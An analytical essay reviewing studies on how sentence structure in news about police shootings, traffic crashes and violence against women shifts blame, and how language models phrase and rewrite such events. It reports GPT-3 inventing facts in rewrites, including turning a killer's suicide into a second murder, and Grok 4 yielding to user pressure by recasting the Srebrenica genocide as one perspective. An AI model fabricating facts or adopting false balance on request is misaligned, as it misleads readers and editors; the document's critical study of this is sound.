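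This comparison is between killings by the same department, so differences between cities in how vaguely police and reporters write can't fully explain the result. But it is still a correlation based on 60 deaths. For example, if several officers fired and nobody yet knows whose bullet killed the man, both the police and the press have reason to write "a man was killed". If the police account does shape the coverage, though, the phrasing habits of a language model that drafts police reports could also carry over into the news.

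The phrasing was also more common where it might help the police most. The gap in its use between police and civilian killings was 13 points when the victim had no reported weapon, but only about 6 points when he reportedly had one. The gap was larger when body-camera footage existed. Moreno-Medina and colleagues suggest that departments may choose vaguer language when they expect criticism, although they acknowledge that these cases could differ in other ways.

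They found little sign that politics explains the pattern. Stations with conservative owners used such phrasing about as often as others did, and it was no more common in Republican-leaning markets than in Democratic ones. Political leaning may have more influence on which facts a story includes. Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, analysed 82,100 news articles about police killings and found that 59% of articles from conservative sources mentioned that the victim was armed, compared with 44% from liberal ones. In the experiment, mentioning that the victim was armed affected judgments of moral responsibility as much as omitting the officer did, and affected penalties more.

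Moreno-Medina and colleagues also looked for effects on real viewers in a large national survey that asked Americans to rate their support for police funding from 1 to 5. They selected respondents whose local television had covered a police killing on the day of the interview or the day before, and compared answers after more and less direct coverage. With controls for personal characteristics, the coefficient was 0.034 for the share of sentences with any of the four kinds of phrasing and 0.053 for the share with no explicit agent. Both were statistically significant. Coverage from the week after the interview showed no such relationship, as one would expect if the earlier coverage influenced the answers.

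But the coefficients are tiny. If the share runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to, going from no such sentences to only such sentences would raise the average answer of 3.59 by about 0.03 or 0.05. The paper reports increases of 9.5% and 14.8% for a rise of only ten percentage points, which do not clearly follow from these coefficients. The researchers also do not know whether the respondents had watched the news. The survey is weak evidence that phrasing on television meaningfully affects support for police funding.

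### Crashes, where nobody meant any harm

Police officers who shoot someone generally mean to shoot, whereas drivers who hit a pedestrian rarely mean to. Crashes are therefore more similar than police shootings to the accidents used in laboratory studies, though in a crash the pedestrian can also be blamed.

Streetsblog SF's *Six ways the media is still blaming the victim* (2019) describes a study led by Kelcie Ralph of US news reports about drivers hitting pedestrians and cyclists. Only 65% of the sentences named an agent, and in 81% of those the agent was the car. "A car hit a cyclist" names an agent but omits the driver. *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* (Hannigan, 2021), an account of the research from Ralph's university, argues that if someone swung a hammer at a stranger, no newspaper would write only that a hammer had hit a person.

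The pattern also appears in French-language news. *Blaming Cyclists, Invisibilising Drivers* (Reymond and Rérat, 2026) examined 204 articles from French-speaking Switzerland about collisions between cyclists and drivers. Only 27% of headlines named an agent, compared with 59% of sentences in the body of the articles. The most common type of headline (30%) followed the form "A cyclist injured", which doesn't mention another vehicle. Many people read only the headline, so they may miss the more informative sentences below it.

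Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three reports of a crash involving a pedestrian. The first imitated ordinary coverage. The second used "crash" instead of "accident", focused on the driver and referred to him rather than to his car. The third also gave crash statistics and described the road. Readers of the ordinary report tended to blame the pedestrian. The driver-focused report shifted blame from the pedestrian to the driver, and the one with context shifted some blame to the road and increased support for redesigning streets. According to BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists adapted from the study, the driver-focused report reduced blame of the victim by 30%.

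Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people and a fictional crash in which a driver kills a pedestrian. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else, then chose the penalties they thought appropriate if a court sentenced the driver.

| Result | Ordinary report | Driver-focused report | Driver-focused report with context |
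|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other causes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Would send the driver to jail | 13.1% | 14.4% | 21.4% |

The driver-focused wording shifted four to five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. Relative to the spread of individual answers, this is a small shift (Cohen's d of about 0.2), similar to the effect of omitting the police officer. Penalties differed only weakly and inconsistently between the first two reports. For example, more readers of the driver-focused report wanted to revoke the driver's licence, but those who did suggested a shorter ban on average.

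Grammar alone can't explain even this modest shift. In the ordinary German report, the pedestrian fell and sustained severe injuries, which German expresses with a reflexive verb, as if he had injured himself. In the driver-focused report, the force of the impact threw him to the ground, which is more vivid and also gives readers some idea of the car's speed. The ordinary US report, according to von Schneidemesser and Caviola, mentioned the pedestrian's dark clothing, which is a fact about visibility, not phrasing.

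The third German report had much larger effects, largely because it contained different facts. It said that the street had no pedestrian crossing there, that drivers often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year. It explained that the man was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, while the others said only that he was on the road for unknown reasons. It also omitted the claim that the driver had "overlooked" him. Blaming the driver more after learning all this is a sensible response to evidence.

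Von Schneidemesser and Caviola recommend "driver hits pedestrian" to journalists and argue that it doesn't incriminate the driver. The sentence could be true even if the pedestrian was at fault, for instance for walking on a motorway where that is illegal. They are right about what the sentence means, but participants in their own study assigned the driver more responsibility after reading a report written this way. A journalist who wants to be fair to both people has no neutral sentence to use. The best remedy is probably to mention the driver and then report what is known about speed, visibility and right of way.

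In the German crash, readers of the first two reports assigned the same share of blame to other causes and differed only in how they divided the rest between driver and pedestrian. In the Super Bowl experiment, by contrast, the wording shifted blame between Timberlake and chance. This may be because a man standing in the road for no known reason looks like a cause of the crash, whereas Jackson was only standing next to Timberlake. If so, leaving out the person who caused an accident is most unfair to victims whose own actions could be seen as a cause.

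A study of headlines about cyclists, however, gives little support to the idea that vague wording usually makes people blame the victim. In *Bike Frames*, Zhao, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) had annotators label 1,500 headlines according to who seemed to be at fault. Of the 623 headlines about crashes or attacks, the annotators judged the cyclist at fault in 36 and someone else in 301, and couldn't tell in the other 286. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to label thousands of US headlines and reported that, of those on general news sites that assigned fault, 63% blamed the cyclist. That is hard to reconcile with the human labels, which put the cyclist at fault in only 11% of the headlines that assigned fault. The human labels are more trustworthy, because the model had trouble recognising headlines that blamed cyclists and the test set contained only about seven of them.

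The annotators were not ordinary readers, and nobody randomly assigned them differently worded reports of the same crash. But they could answer "unknown", while participants in the German experiment had to divide all of the responsibility, even if they thought the report gave too little information to judge. Some of the blame assigned to the pedestrian may have come from participants who would have preferred to answer "unknown".

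## Reports of violence against women, and software that rewrites them

People often hold victims of rape and domestic violence partly responsible. A pedestrian standing in the road can look like a cause of the crash that kills him, but a woman whose husband attacks her has done nothing comparable. "The woman was raped" leaves out the rapist and makes the woman the subject of the sentence, so it could change what readers think of either of them.

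### When the victim is the subject

Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, classified 1,501 verbs from news stories as active or passive. Bohner (2001), in *Writing about rape*, reports that they found "raped" in the passive 70% of the time and "murdered" 76%, compared with 56% for "robbed", 40% for "touched" and 27% for "thanked" and "forgave".

Journalists can have good reasons for this. As with shootings, the attacker may be unknown, or the law may forbid naming a suspect. In a murder case, the victim can't describe the attack. A follow-up by Henley and colleagues also suggested that the negative meaning of these verbs could explain the pattern, in which case it has little to do with violence against women in particular.

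The writers in Bohner's own study had none of these reasons, because they had seen who committed the rape and had no editor or lawyer to worry about. They were 67 students at a German university, and each watched one of two silent film scenes and then described it. In one scene, two men follow a woman who is walking home at night, and one of them rapes her. In the other, a woman in a short skirt dances and seems to flirt with a man in a bar before he rapes her. The students used the passive for 23% of the rapist's actions during the rape, compared with 14% of his other actions and 6% of what the woman did before or after it. These figures include nominalizations such as "then the rape occurred". In German generally, about 7% of verbs are passive.

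Among students who had seen the bar scene, those who agreed more with rape myths used the passive more. Rape myths are beliefs that excuse rapists or blame their victims, such as that women provoke rape by how they dress. The correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the other scene, but the difference was not significant. The 20 students who used the verb "to rape" in their headline, whether active or passive, rated the woman's responsibility at 1.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 47 who used the noun "rape" or avoided the word rated it at 2.6. Part of this gap may come from the films, because the comparison combines both groups and students who saw the bar scene held the woman more responsible.

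This evidence about writers fits the finding that people's descriptions of an accident reflect what they already think of it. Evidence that the passive affects readers is weaker. Henley and colleagues gave 54 students mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder. After passive reports of violence against women, men thought that the victim had suffered less harm and that the attacker was less responsible. Women did not, but both sexes became more accepting of such violence. With so few participants, the difference between men and women could easily be chance. According to Bohner, another experiment from 1995, by Lamb and Keon, found no difference between active and passive. In Bohner's own 1998 experiment, the passive made no difference to readers who rejected rape myths. Readers who accepted them held the rapist less responsible after a passive report if the story contained details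 that fitted the myths, and more responsible if it didn't.

Niemi and Young (2016) tested the effect of the victim's position in the sentence more directly. They gave 343 people four short accounts of sexual assaults. In one version, the victim was the subject of about three quarters of the sentences, and in the other the perpetrator was. For example, in the first version a sales clerk called Lisa "is approached by" a modelling agent called Dan and "accompanies him to his studio", while in the second Dan "approaches" her and "takes her to his studio". Participants then rated how responsible each person was and divided 100% of the blame among the victim, the perpetrator and the circumstances.

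Participants gave victims about three percentage points more of the blame when the victims were the subject of most sentences (Cohen's d = 0.24). They also rated the victims as more responsible (d = 0.33), thought of more things the victims could have done differently (d = 0.31) and were less likely to say that the perpetrator had forced the victims (d = 0.58). The perpetrator's share of the blame and his rated responsibility did not change reliably.

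This differs from the effect of leaving the police officer out of a report of a shooting, which made readers hold the officer less responsible. Both versions name Dan and make clear what he did, but making Lisa the subject drew attention to her choices. An editor who adds the attacker's name to a report may therefore correct the omission but still leave attention on the victim's choices. Banning passives would not help either, since "Lisa accompanies him" is active.

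However, the versions differ in more than who comes first. Unlike "takes", "accompanies" suggests that Lisa went willingly. In one version she "starts to get scared", while in the other Dan keeps asking, "scaring her". These differences could explain why the wording had its largest effect on judgments of force. Readers whose moral values emphasized loyalty, obedience and purity blamed victims more, and this relationship was about twice as strong as the effect of wording on blame.

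People may assign more responsibility to the subject of a sentence partly because they notice it more. Bohner describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird asked people to draw sentences such as "Red is followed by Blue" with coloured crayons. Most gave more space to the colour that was the subject, especially if the sentence was passive. But attention to a victim could just as well produce sympathy, as Bohner points out, so something else must determine whether it leads to sympathy or blame.

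How much emphasis affects blame may depend on the reader's attitude. In *When she is Standing Left, she Might be Blamed*, Halicki, Hauser and Wänke (2022) used pictures instead of sentences. They showed 84 German-speaking men images of a man and a woman together and told them that sexual violence had followed. The images were mirrored for some participants, so that the woman stood on the left for some and on the right for others. People who read from left to right tend to put the subject of a sentence on the left when they picture it. Position had no significant effect overall, but it mattered more to men who accepted more rape myths. According to the published estimates, men one standard deviation above average in rape myth acceptance shifted about a third of a point of responsibility towards the woman, on a seven-point scale, when she stood on the left. For men one standard deviation below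 average, the difference was close to zero. This supports the idea that emphasis alone can affect blame, at least among people who are already inclined to blame the victim.

*The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court* (Langen, 2024) measured victim blaming by how often judges mentioned the victim as the grammatical subject. It used 43,088 opinions of US appellate courts, 15,307 of them about sexual offences, to test whether judges mentioned victims of sexual offences this way less often after the #MeToo movement began in October 2017, compared with victims of other crimes. Neither this measure nor two others showed a clear change, although the movement may have slightly accelerated an existing trend after a long delay.

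The measure may not be a good guide to blame in this setting. A court can hardly report a victim's evidence without making her the subject, and "she testified that he raped her" doesn't blame her. The experiments varied the subject while keeping the story roughly constant, but in real documents, how often a victim is the subject also depends on what she did and said.

### Calling someone the victim

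Writers can also influence readers by calling someone a "victim". Stephen Flusberg and colleagues published four experiments on this practice, which they call victim framing, in 2022. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) summarises those experiments and adds five more. In most of the 2022 experiments, people read a fictional news report in which a student accuses a man of sexual assault and he denies it. Depending on the version, the headline and a quotation from a friend called her a victim of assault, called him a victim of false allegations, or did not use the word. Readers tended to support whichever person the report called a victim.

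In three of the four experiments, participants also copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. The label had a reliable effect only on people who copied out a passage containing it. Flusberg and colleagues take this as a sign that these readers assumed the word was chosen to indicate who deserved support. Other readers either did not make this inference or gave more weight to the facts. A few may have noticed the hint and rejected it. In a report about Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court justice whom Christine Blasey Ford accused of assault, readers who did not cite the label supported him less when the report called him a victim.

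The five newer experiments, with 2,941 participants, found the same pattern in other situations. These included a woman accused of assaulting a man, assaults between people of the same sex, a man accused of hitting his girlfriend, and a police officer who shot an unarmed civilian. The label even helped a man who called himself the victim, though readers had an obvious reason to distrust him.

These results favour the explanation that readers infer an opinion from the wording. They don't prove it, because participants chose the influential passage after giving their judgments, and Flusberg and colleagues call the measure indirect. Labels are also easier to notice than grammatical constructions. Few readers of "Lisa is approached by Dan" would pick out the passive as what persuaded them, so grammar may work differently.

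### How Italian readers see a killing in the news

Italian researchers Meluzzi et al. (2021) gave 274 people an invented news report of a man's violence against a woman, varying only the grammatical construction that described the violence. Passives and nominalizations could lead readers to assign the perpetrator less responsibility.

*Dead or Murdered?* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022) used 400 sentences from a collection of 2,734 Italian news articles about femicide, the killing of women because they are women. The 240 participants, mostly recruited through universities, each rated up to 50 sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. One group rated how much a sentence focused on the murderer, another how much it described the death as caused by a human being, and a third how much it accused the murderer. For comparison, participants also rated alternatives to the murderer, such as the victim,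 a weapon or an emotion. The researchers expected, for example, that "Her husband's jealousy killed her" would focus on the murderer without presenting him as the cause.

| Type of sentence | Focus on the murderer | Focus on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Active ("he killed her") | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Passive ("she was killed") | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Noun ("the murder") | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Intransitive ("she died") | 1.9 | 3.9 |

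The passive halved the focus on the murderer and increased the focus on the victim, while a noun such as "the murder" reduced the focus on both. So the noun may hide the killer about as well as the passive does, without drawing attention to the woman. But these were real sentences about different cases, so they also differed in what they reported.

The question about blame was "The sentence accuses...", followed by the murderer, the victim and so on. On average, readers gave the murderer 2.35 and the victim 0.49. These ratings measure whom readers think a sentence accuses, not whom they personally blame. A reader can see that "a tragic incident occurred in Rome" accuses nobody and still think the killer entirely to blame. The ratings are therefore better evidence that people notice a writer's slant than that the slant changes their minds.

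Minnema and colleagues then trained software to predict the ratings from the text. Their best model was a version of BERT, an earlier kind of language model that analyses text instead of writing it. It predicted focus better than blame, and ratings of the murderer better than ratings of the victim. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how readers would see thousands of sentences without asking anyone.

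### Asking a model to assign more responsibility

With the predictor, researchers could also check whether software could change the slant of a sentence. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as rewriting a sentence about violence to make the perpetrator seem more responsible without changing the facts. For example, "Woman murdered by husband" becomes "Man murders wife".

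The researchers tried two language models. The first was mBART. They had no large collection of exact rewrites, so they trained it on separate sets of sentences that put little or much blame on the murderer. One copy of the model learned to rewrite sentences to increase the blame, a second copy learned to reduce it, and each produced training examples for the other. In two variants, mBART also received facts about the case, such as the names, the weapon and the relationship between killer and victim.

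The other model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which needed no training for the task. The researchers either told it to rewrite the sentence with a focus on the culprit or gave it examples to imitate. Some examples were random pairs of sentences from the news, and others came from two small sets of GPT-3 rewrites that the researchers had selected.

In the results table, a predicted blame score of 0 is average for such sentences, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The last two columns are people's ratings out of 10.

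| Version | Blame on the murderer, predicted by software | Responsibility of the perpetrator | Similarity to the original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | −0.51 | not rated | – |
| mBART | −0.25 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| mBART, case facts after the sentence | −0.19 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| mBART, case facts before the sentence | 0.28 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | −0.16 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3, random examples | −0.38 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
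| GPT-3, first selected set | 0.11 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3, second selected set | −0.12 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Journalists' higher-blame sentences on the same cases | 0.45 | not rated | – |

By the software's estimate, every version put more blame on the murderer than the original did, but less than the journalists' more direct sentences. GPT-3 with the first set of selected examples was the best compromise, since it raised the blame score by about 0.6 standard deviations and mostly kept the content.

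There is much less evidence from people. Only four people, all from the researchers' personal networks, rated the rewrites of 50 sentences, and Minnema and colleagues call this a pilot. They report no human ratings of the originals, so the comparison of blame before and after rewriting relies on the predictor. However, the four people ranked the seven versions in almost the same order as the software did. The only difference was which of the two selected sets worked better. The software therefore seems to detect something that people also notice.

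Most of the evidence on wording and blame concerns sentences that people wrote, but here a model wrote them, and readers saw more responsibility in some of its versions than in others. The researchers had asked the model to vary responsibility, so the result doesn't show what a model does when nobody mentions blame.

It is less clear how much of the change came from wording alone. The version of mBART whose rewrites conveyed the most responsibility was also rated least similar to the originals, because it added facts. In one example, the original headline reports that a woman has been found dead at home and that her partner is a suspect. The rewrite names them both and says that he has been arrested for murder, so readers who see more blame in it are responding to new information.

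GPT-3 did not have those facts and, according to Minnema and colleagues, often invented them, though the paper doesn't report how often. In one alarming example, someone, apparently a relative or neighbour, asks a journalist how people are supposed to feel after two deaths. A man had stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself. GPT-3 kept the question but added that a man had killed first his ex-wife and then his new partner, which turned the killer's suicide into a second murder. A hurried editor might well believe this version. Some models also added opinions, for instance that the perpetrator had no right to live.

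The version of GPT-3 in this study dates from 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. A current model would almost certainly follow the instruction better and write more naturally. But "there have been two deaths" doesn't show who killed whom, so any model would have to leave the sentence unchanged, request the rest of the article or invent the missing details. A repeat of the study should count how often each happens.

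### Is such rewriting advocacy?

One can object that a tool designed to increase blame is a tool for advocacy. Some people who analyse such news have openly political aims. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops in which participants, as a feminist practice, labelled news of killed women. It lists active sentences such as "he killed his wife" among good practices because they emphasise the perpetrator's responsibility. A newspaper that adopted this rule for every case would sometimes accuse an innocent man. Even a slight rewrite can prejudge guilt. In the case of the woman found dead at home, the original headline said that her partner "is suspected", and GPT-3 changed this to "the principal suspect".

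Minnema and colleagues share some of this concern. They say nobody should treat the rewrites as truer or better than the originals, or use them to tell journalists how to write.

The usual reply is that the original wording isn't neutral either. *Double standards in sentence structure* compared accounts of domestic violence by men and by women, in published news and in stories people wrote for the study. Writers used the passive more often when the perpetrator was a man. Legal caution can't easily explain this, since a woman has the same right to a fair trial. It also can't explain why Bohner's students used the passive to describe a rape they had just watched.

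This reply shows that journalists should not treat the passive as a safe default, but it doesn't justify making a suspect sound guiltier. The task is flawed because it sets a target for blame, when a writer should aim for an accurate account of who did what and how certain it is. "He stabbed her" is direct and fair after a conviction. Before one, a journalist can write "prosecutors say that he stabbed her", which names him as the agent and makes clear that this is still an accusation.

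## How language models phrase events by default

In the Italian experiment, GPT-3 put more responsibility on the killer because the researchers asked it to. Most people who ask a language model for a summary or report don't mention responsibility, so the model's defaults determine how each sentence presents the agent. Linguists have started to measure these defaults, mostly to learn how models' prose differs from people's rather than to study blame.

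### Fewer agentless passives, more nominalizations

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 human-written English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and transcribed speech. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each from every text, gave the first to a model and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style and tone. They then compared the model's continuation with the second passage, using software to count 66 features of vocabulary and grammar from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber that includes agentless passives and nominalizations.

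The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4o used agentless passives at about half the human rate but nominalizations at 2.1 times the human rate. Models further trained to answer questions and carry out requests (instruction tuning) used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. The two Llama versions without this training were much closer to human rates for both features. This difference from human writing probably comes from instruction tuning rather than from the human text that models learn from first.

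Language models use half as many agentless passives as people do, which counts against the suspicion that AI hides culprits behind the passive. But a nominalization can leave out the agent too. Reinhart and colleagues quote a sentence by Llama that begins "These schemes can help to reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", which doesn't mention anyone who cuts down trees or pollutes. A model that replaces passives with nouns may therefore leave out just as many agents.

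These models date from 2024, but other studies suggest that other models share the pattern. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, continue British texts. Most models moved these texts towards the less abstract end of one of Biber's scales. This fits the result for GPT-4o because passives count as abstract, although the scale also includes other features. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven open models on five kinds of text, including BBC news. Nearly every model used more nominalizations and fewer past-tense verbs than people in every kind of text, with a few exceptions in fiction. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found the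 same two differences in the much older GPT-3.5, along with fewer third-person pronouns.

Nieth and colleagues also showed that the pattern doesn't depend on Reinhart and colleagues' test setup. They used prompts that described the situation and topic without quoting the original text, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Adding up to three human examples usually brought the style only slightly closer to human writing.

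A model's default phrasing can vary with its instructions, however. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 once with a short instruction and once with the long standing instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and the English texts differed considerably in style. A hospital that adds its own standing instructions to an assistant may get different phrasing from the same model.

### What the counts leave out

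None of these studies held the event constant. In Reinhart and colleagues' test, the model had to invent what happened next. If the human author then reported that the police had arrested a man, and the model described the mood in the town, they would use the passive differently because they were writing about different things. For the BBC articles in Nieth and colleagues' study, the dataset supplies a one-sentence summary of each story. A model that works from one sentence may use abstract nouns because it has few facts about who did what.

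The counts also include many sentences in which no one has a reason to hide who acted. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), which uses the same list of features, gives "The predicted income is computed as follows" as an example of an agentless passive. A model that wrote fewer such sentences would have a lower count of agentless passives even if it described every shooting as vaguely as before.

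The count of nominalizations is even less suited to the question. Software based on Biber's list usually recognizes them by endings such as "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" and "-ity", so it counts "robustness", which is not an action, but misses "shooting" and "collision". It also doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account, so it counts "the nurse's miscalculation" and "a miscalculation" the same way.

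To study blame, researchers would need to measure how often a model leaves out an agent it has information about when it describes harm, much as Moreno-Medina and colleagues did for television news. Essays, blogs and film scripts can't provide this figure.

### What models do to a person's draft

Studies of editing avoid one of these problems, because the model starts from a text that already contains the facts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku.

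Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models reduced the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%. When students revised their own essays, the frequency of any word class typically changed by less than 5%. The models thus changed far more than they were asked to, but the drop in pronouns doesn't mean that they left out agents. Many of the lost pronouns probably came from phrases like "I think", which can be removed without obscuring who did what. Changing "he" to "the driver" also removes a pronoun, and it makes the agent clearer.

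In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". After a general revision by gpt-5-mini, this became "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The revision omits the woman, and "involving" leaves open what the car did, much as "officer-involved shooting" leaves open what the officer did. Counting passive verbs would miss this change because neither phrase has one. The new version is defensible because "at the hands of" suggests that the car was at fault, and a human safety driver was also on board. But the student chose the original wording, and a person who asks for help with style may not notice that the description of a death has changed. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate heavy rewriting, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

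The newest models also tend to give lifeless subjects verbs that normally need living ones, which may matter for blame. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with film subtitles, answers on programming forums and student essays. This pattern was more common in the writing of all nine models than in the comparison texts. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that "a song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item", and Kimi K2.5 wrote that an objection "misunderstands" how community service works.

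To check whether the models could have made the same points more plainly, Clark and colleagues had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which mostly preserves the meaning but replaces unusual phrasing with common phrasing. Inanimate subjects became less frequent in the texts of almost all the recent models, so an ordinary alternative was often available. The older Llama models' texts changed much less.

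Clark and colleagues were interested in how hard such sentences are to read and did not study blame or count passives. But a lifeless subject can replace a person. "The schedule left one nurse in charge of thirty beds" is an agentive description without a passive or nominalization, and it doesn't mention the manager who wrote the schedule. If models are unusually ready to make things agents, they could shift blame from people to things, as Posavec's drone story may have done, even while avoiding the passive. Nobody seems to have tested this.

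Companies train models to solve problems in few words, and this may be one reason models leave out agents, since doing so saves words. An experiment by Clark and colleagues gives this idea little support. They trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences and penalised it for length. The model learned to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, for instance by dropping an optional "that", and did the same in similar constructions that had not come up in training. When the researchers tested four unrelated constructions, the preference carried over to the possessive but not to the other three, one of which involved passives. However, the model was small and the task was narrow.

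Default phrasing also changes between releases. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons on features that make text hard to read. A result for one model may not hold for the version released a few months later.

### Summaries of the news

Because a summary has to leave things out, it can easily omit who performed an action. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They report that the summaries changed the framing of the original in 21.86% of cases. For the interviews alone, the rate was 22% to 26%, depending on the model.

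However, they measure "framing" by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. The most common changes in the news summaries were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative. These changes reveal little about agents, because a summary could replace "a police officer killed a man" with "A man died in an officer-involved shooting", which is about as negative, without changing the classification. The four models, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, are also out of date. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares summaries from 27 systems with human summaries of BBC articles, but the share of summaries that count as "framed" also doesn't show whether a known agent is missing.

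Alessa and colleagues also found that, on average, the summaries resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle or the end. The difference was small, and only 4% to 6% of the news summaries passed the researchers' threshold for a clear bias towards the beginning. But in television reports of police killings, journalists were most likely to leave out the officer in the opening sentences. A summary that draws more on the opening could therefore omit an officer whom the journalist named later. Researchers could test this by having models summarize stories that name the officer only in a later sentence, then counting how often the summaries mention the officer.

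### Does the phrasing depend on who acted?

A model that leaves out every agent equally often would be vague but not biased. Naming rebels who kill civilians while leaving out soldiers who do the same would be worse.

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, come closest to this question, although they tested how models label events, not how they describe them in sentences. They gave six models short descriptions of 1,000 violent or political events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon. State forces, such as the army or police, were the actors in half of the events. The models assigned each event to one of six categories, such as battles, protests or violence against civilians. The researchers compared these answers with those of ACLED, an organisation whose staff record and classify such events. Four of the models were small open ones, and the other two, whose names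 begin with "AfroConfli", had extra training on African events from ACLED.

The table gives the differences between state and non-state actors in percentage points. A negative number means the model used the label "violence against civilians" less often for state actors.

| Model | All events, Nigeria | Real violence against civilians, Nigeria | Real violence against civilians, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|
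| Gemma 3 4B | −18.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −36.4 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −32.3 | −22.5 | +2.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −32.7 | −12.5 | +8.9 |
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6 | −3.8 |

The numbers for all events in Nigeria compare different events, although the paper's abstract describes such a gap as a difference "in identical tactical contexts". Soldiers may appear more often in records of battles, and armed groups in records of attacks on villages. AfroConfliLLAMA classified 97% of the Nigerian events correctly. With 500 events on each side, that means about 30 mistakes, which can change the gap by six points at most. At least 25 of its 31.7 points must therefore reflect a real difference between the events. By the same reasoning, Gemma's smaller gap is less accurate than the others, not fairer.

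The columns on real violence against civilians are better evidence because they include only events that ACLED classified that way. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised such violence 22.5 points less often when state forces had committed it, which would be a serious failing in a tool used to monitor human rights abuses. But Gemma and Llama showed almost no difference in Nigeria, and in Cameroon OLMo recognised violence by state forces more often than violence by others. Small models evidently make mistakes that depend on the actor, but these don't always favour the state.

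Muki and Owolabi also tested the effect of the actor alone by changing only the actor in a description, for example from "police" to an unidentified armed group. For Cameroon, the labels changed in 0% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, which was not significantly more often than after neutral edits. With about 45 altered descriptions per model and only 15 neutral edits for comparison, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

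Other wording changes had a clearer effect. In the Nigerian descriptions, adding "unprovoked" changed the label in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Muki and Owolabi regard this as a weakness because the facts stay the same, but an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle, so a careful human reader might change the label too. Either way, a loaded word in one account can influence how a model classifies the event, and people who rely on that classification may never see the word.

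*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) examines how models write about responsibility for atrocities. Nine configurations of models from four companies each took part in 90 short conversations about real conflicts, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers. An answer could fail, for example, through false balance, presenting "both sides" when courts or strong evidence have already established who was responsible. Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4.

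When users pushed for balance, five of the nine configurations failed 80% to 100% of the time. In one such conversation, a user wanted a more neutral summary of the Srebrenica genocide and suggested "the Srebrenica events". Grok 4 put that phrase in the title and presented the legal finding of genocide as one perspective among others. The phrase leaves out both the killers and the killing, but the user suggested it, so it doesn't show the model's default wording. In the basic scenarios, which lacked such pressure, most configurations failed in two or three of 15 conversations (13% to 20%). These failures also include other faults, such as overlooking an ethnic slur, so the rate of false balance alone may be lower.

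Models may also write neutrally when nobody asks them to. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who had a model write much of the text than among people without access to one. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would also avoid taking sides about a crash or an assault, where facts can settle the matter.

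### Do readers blame people differently?

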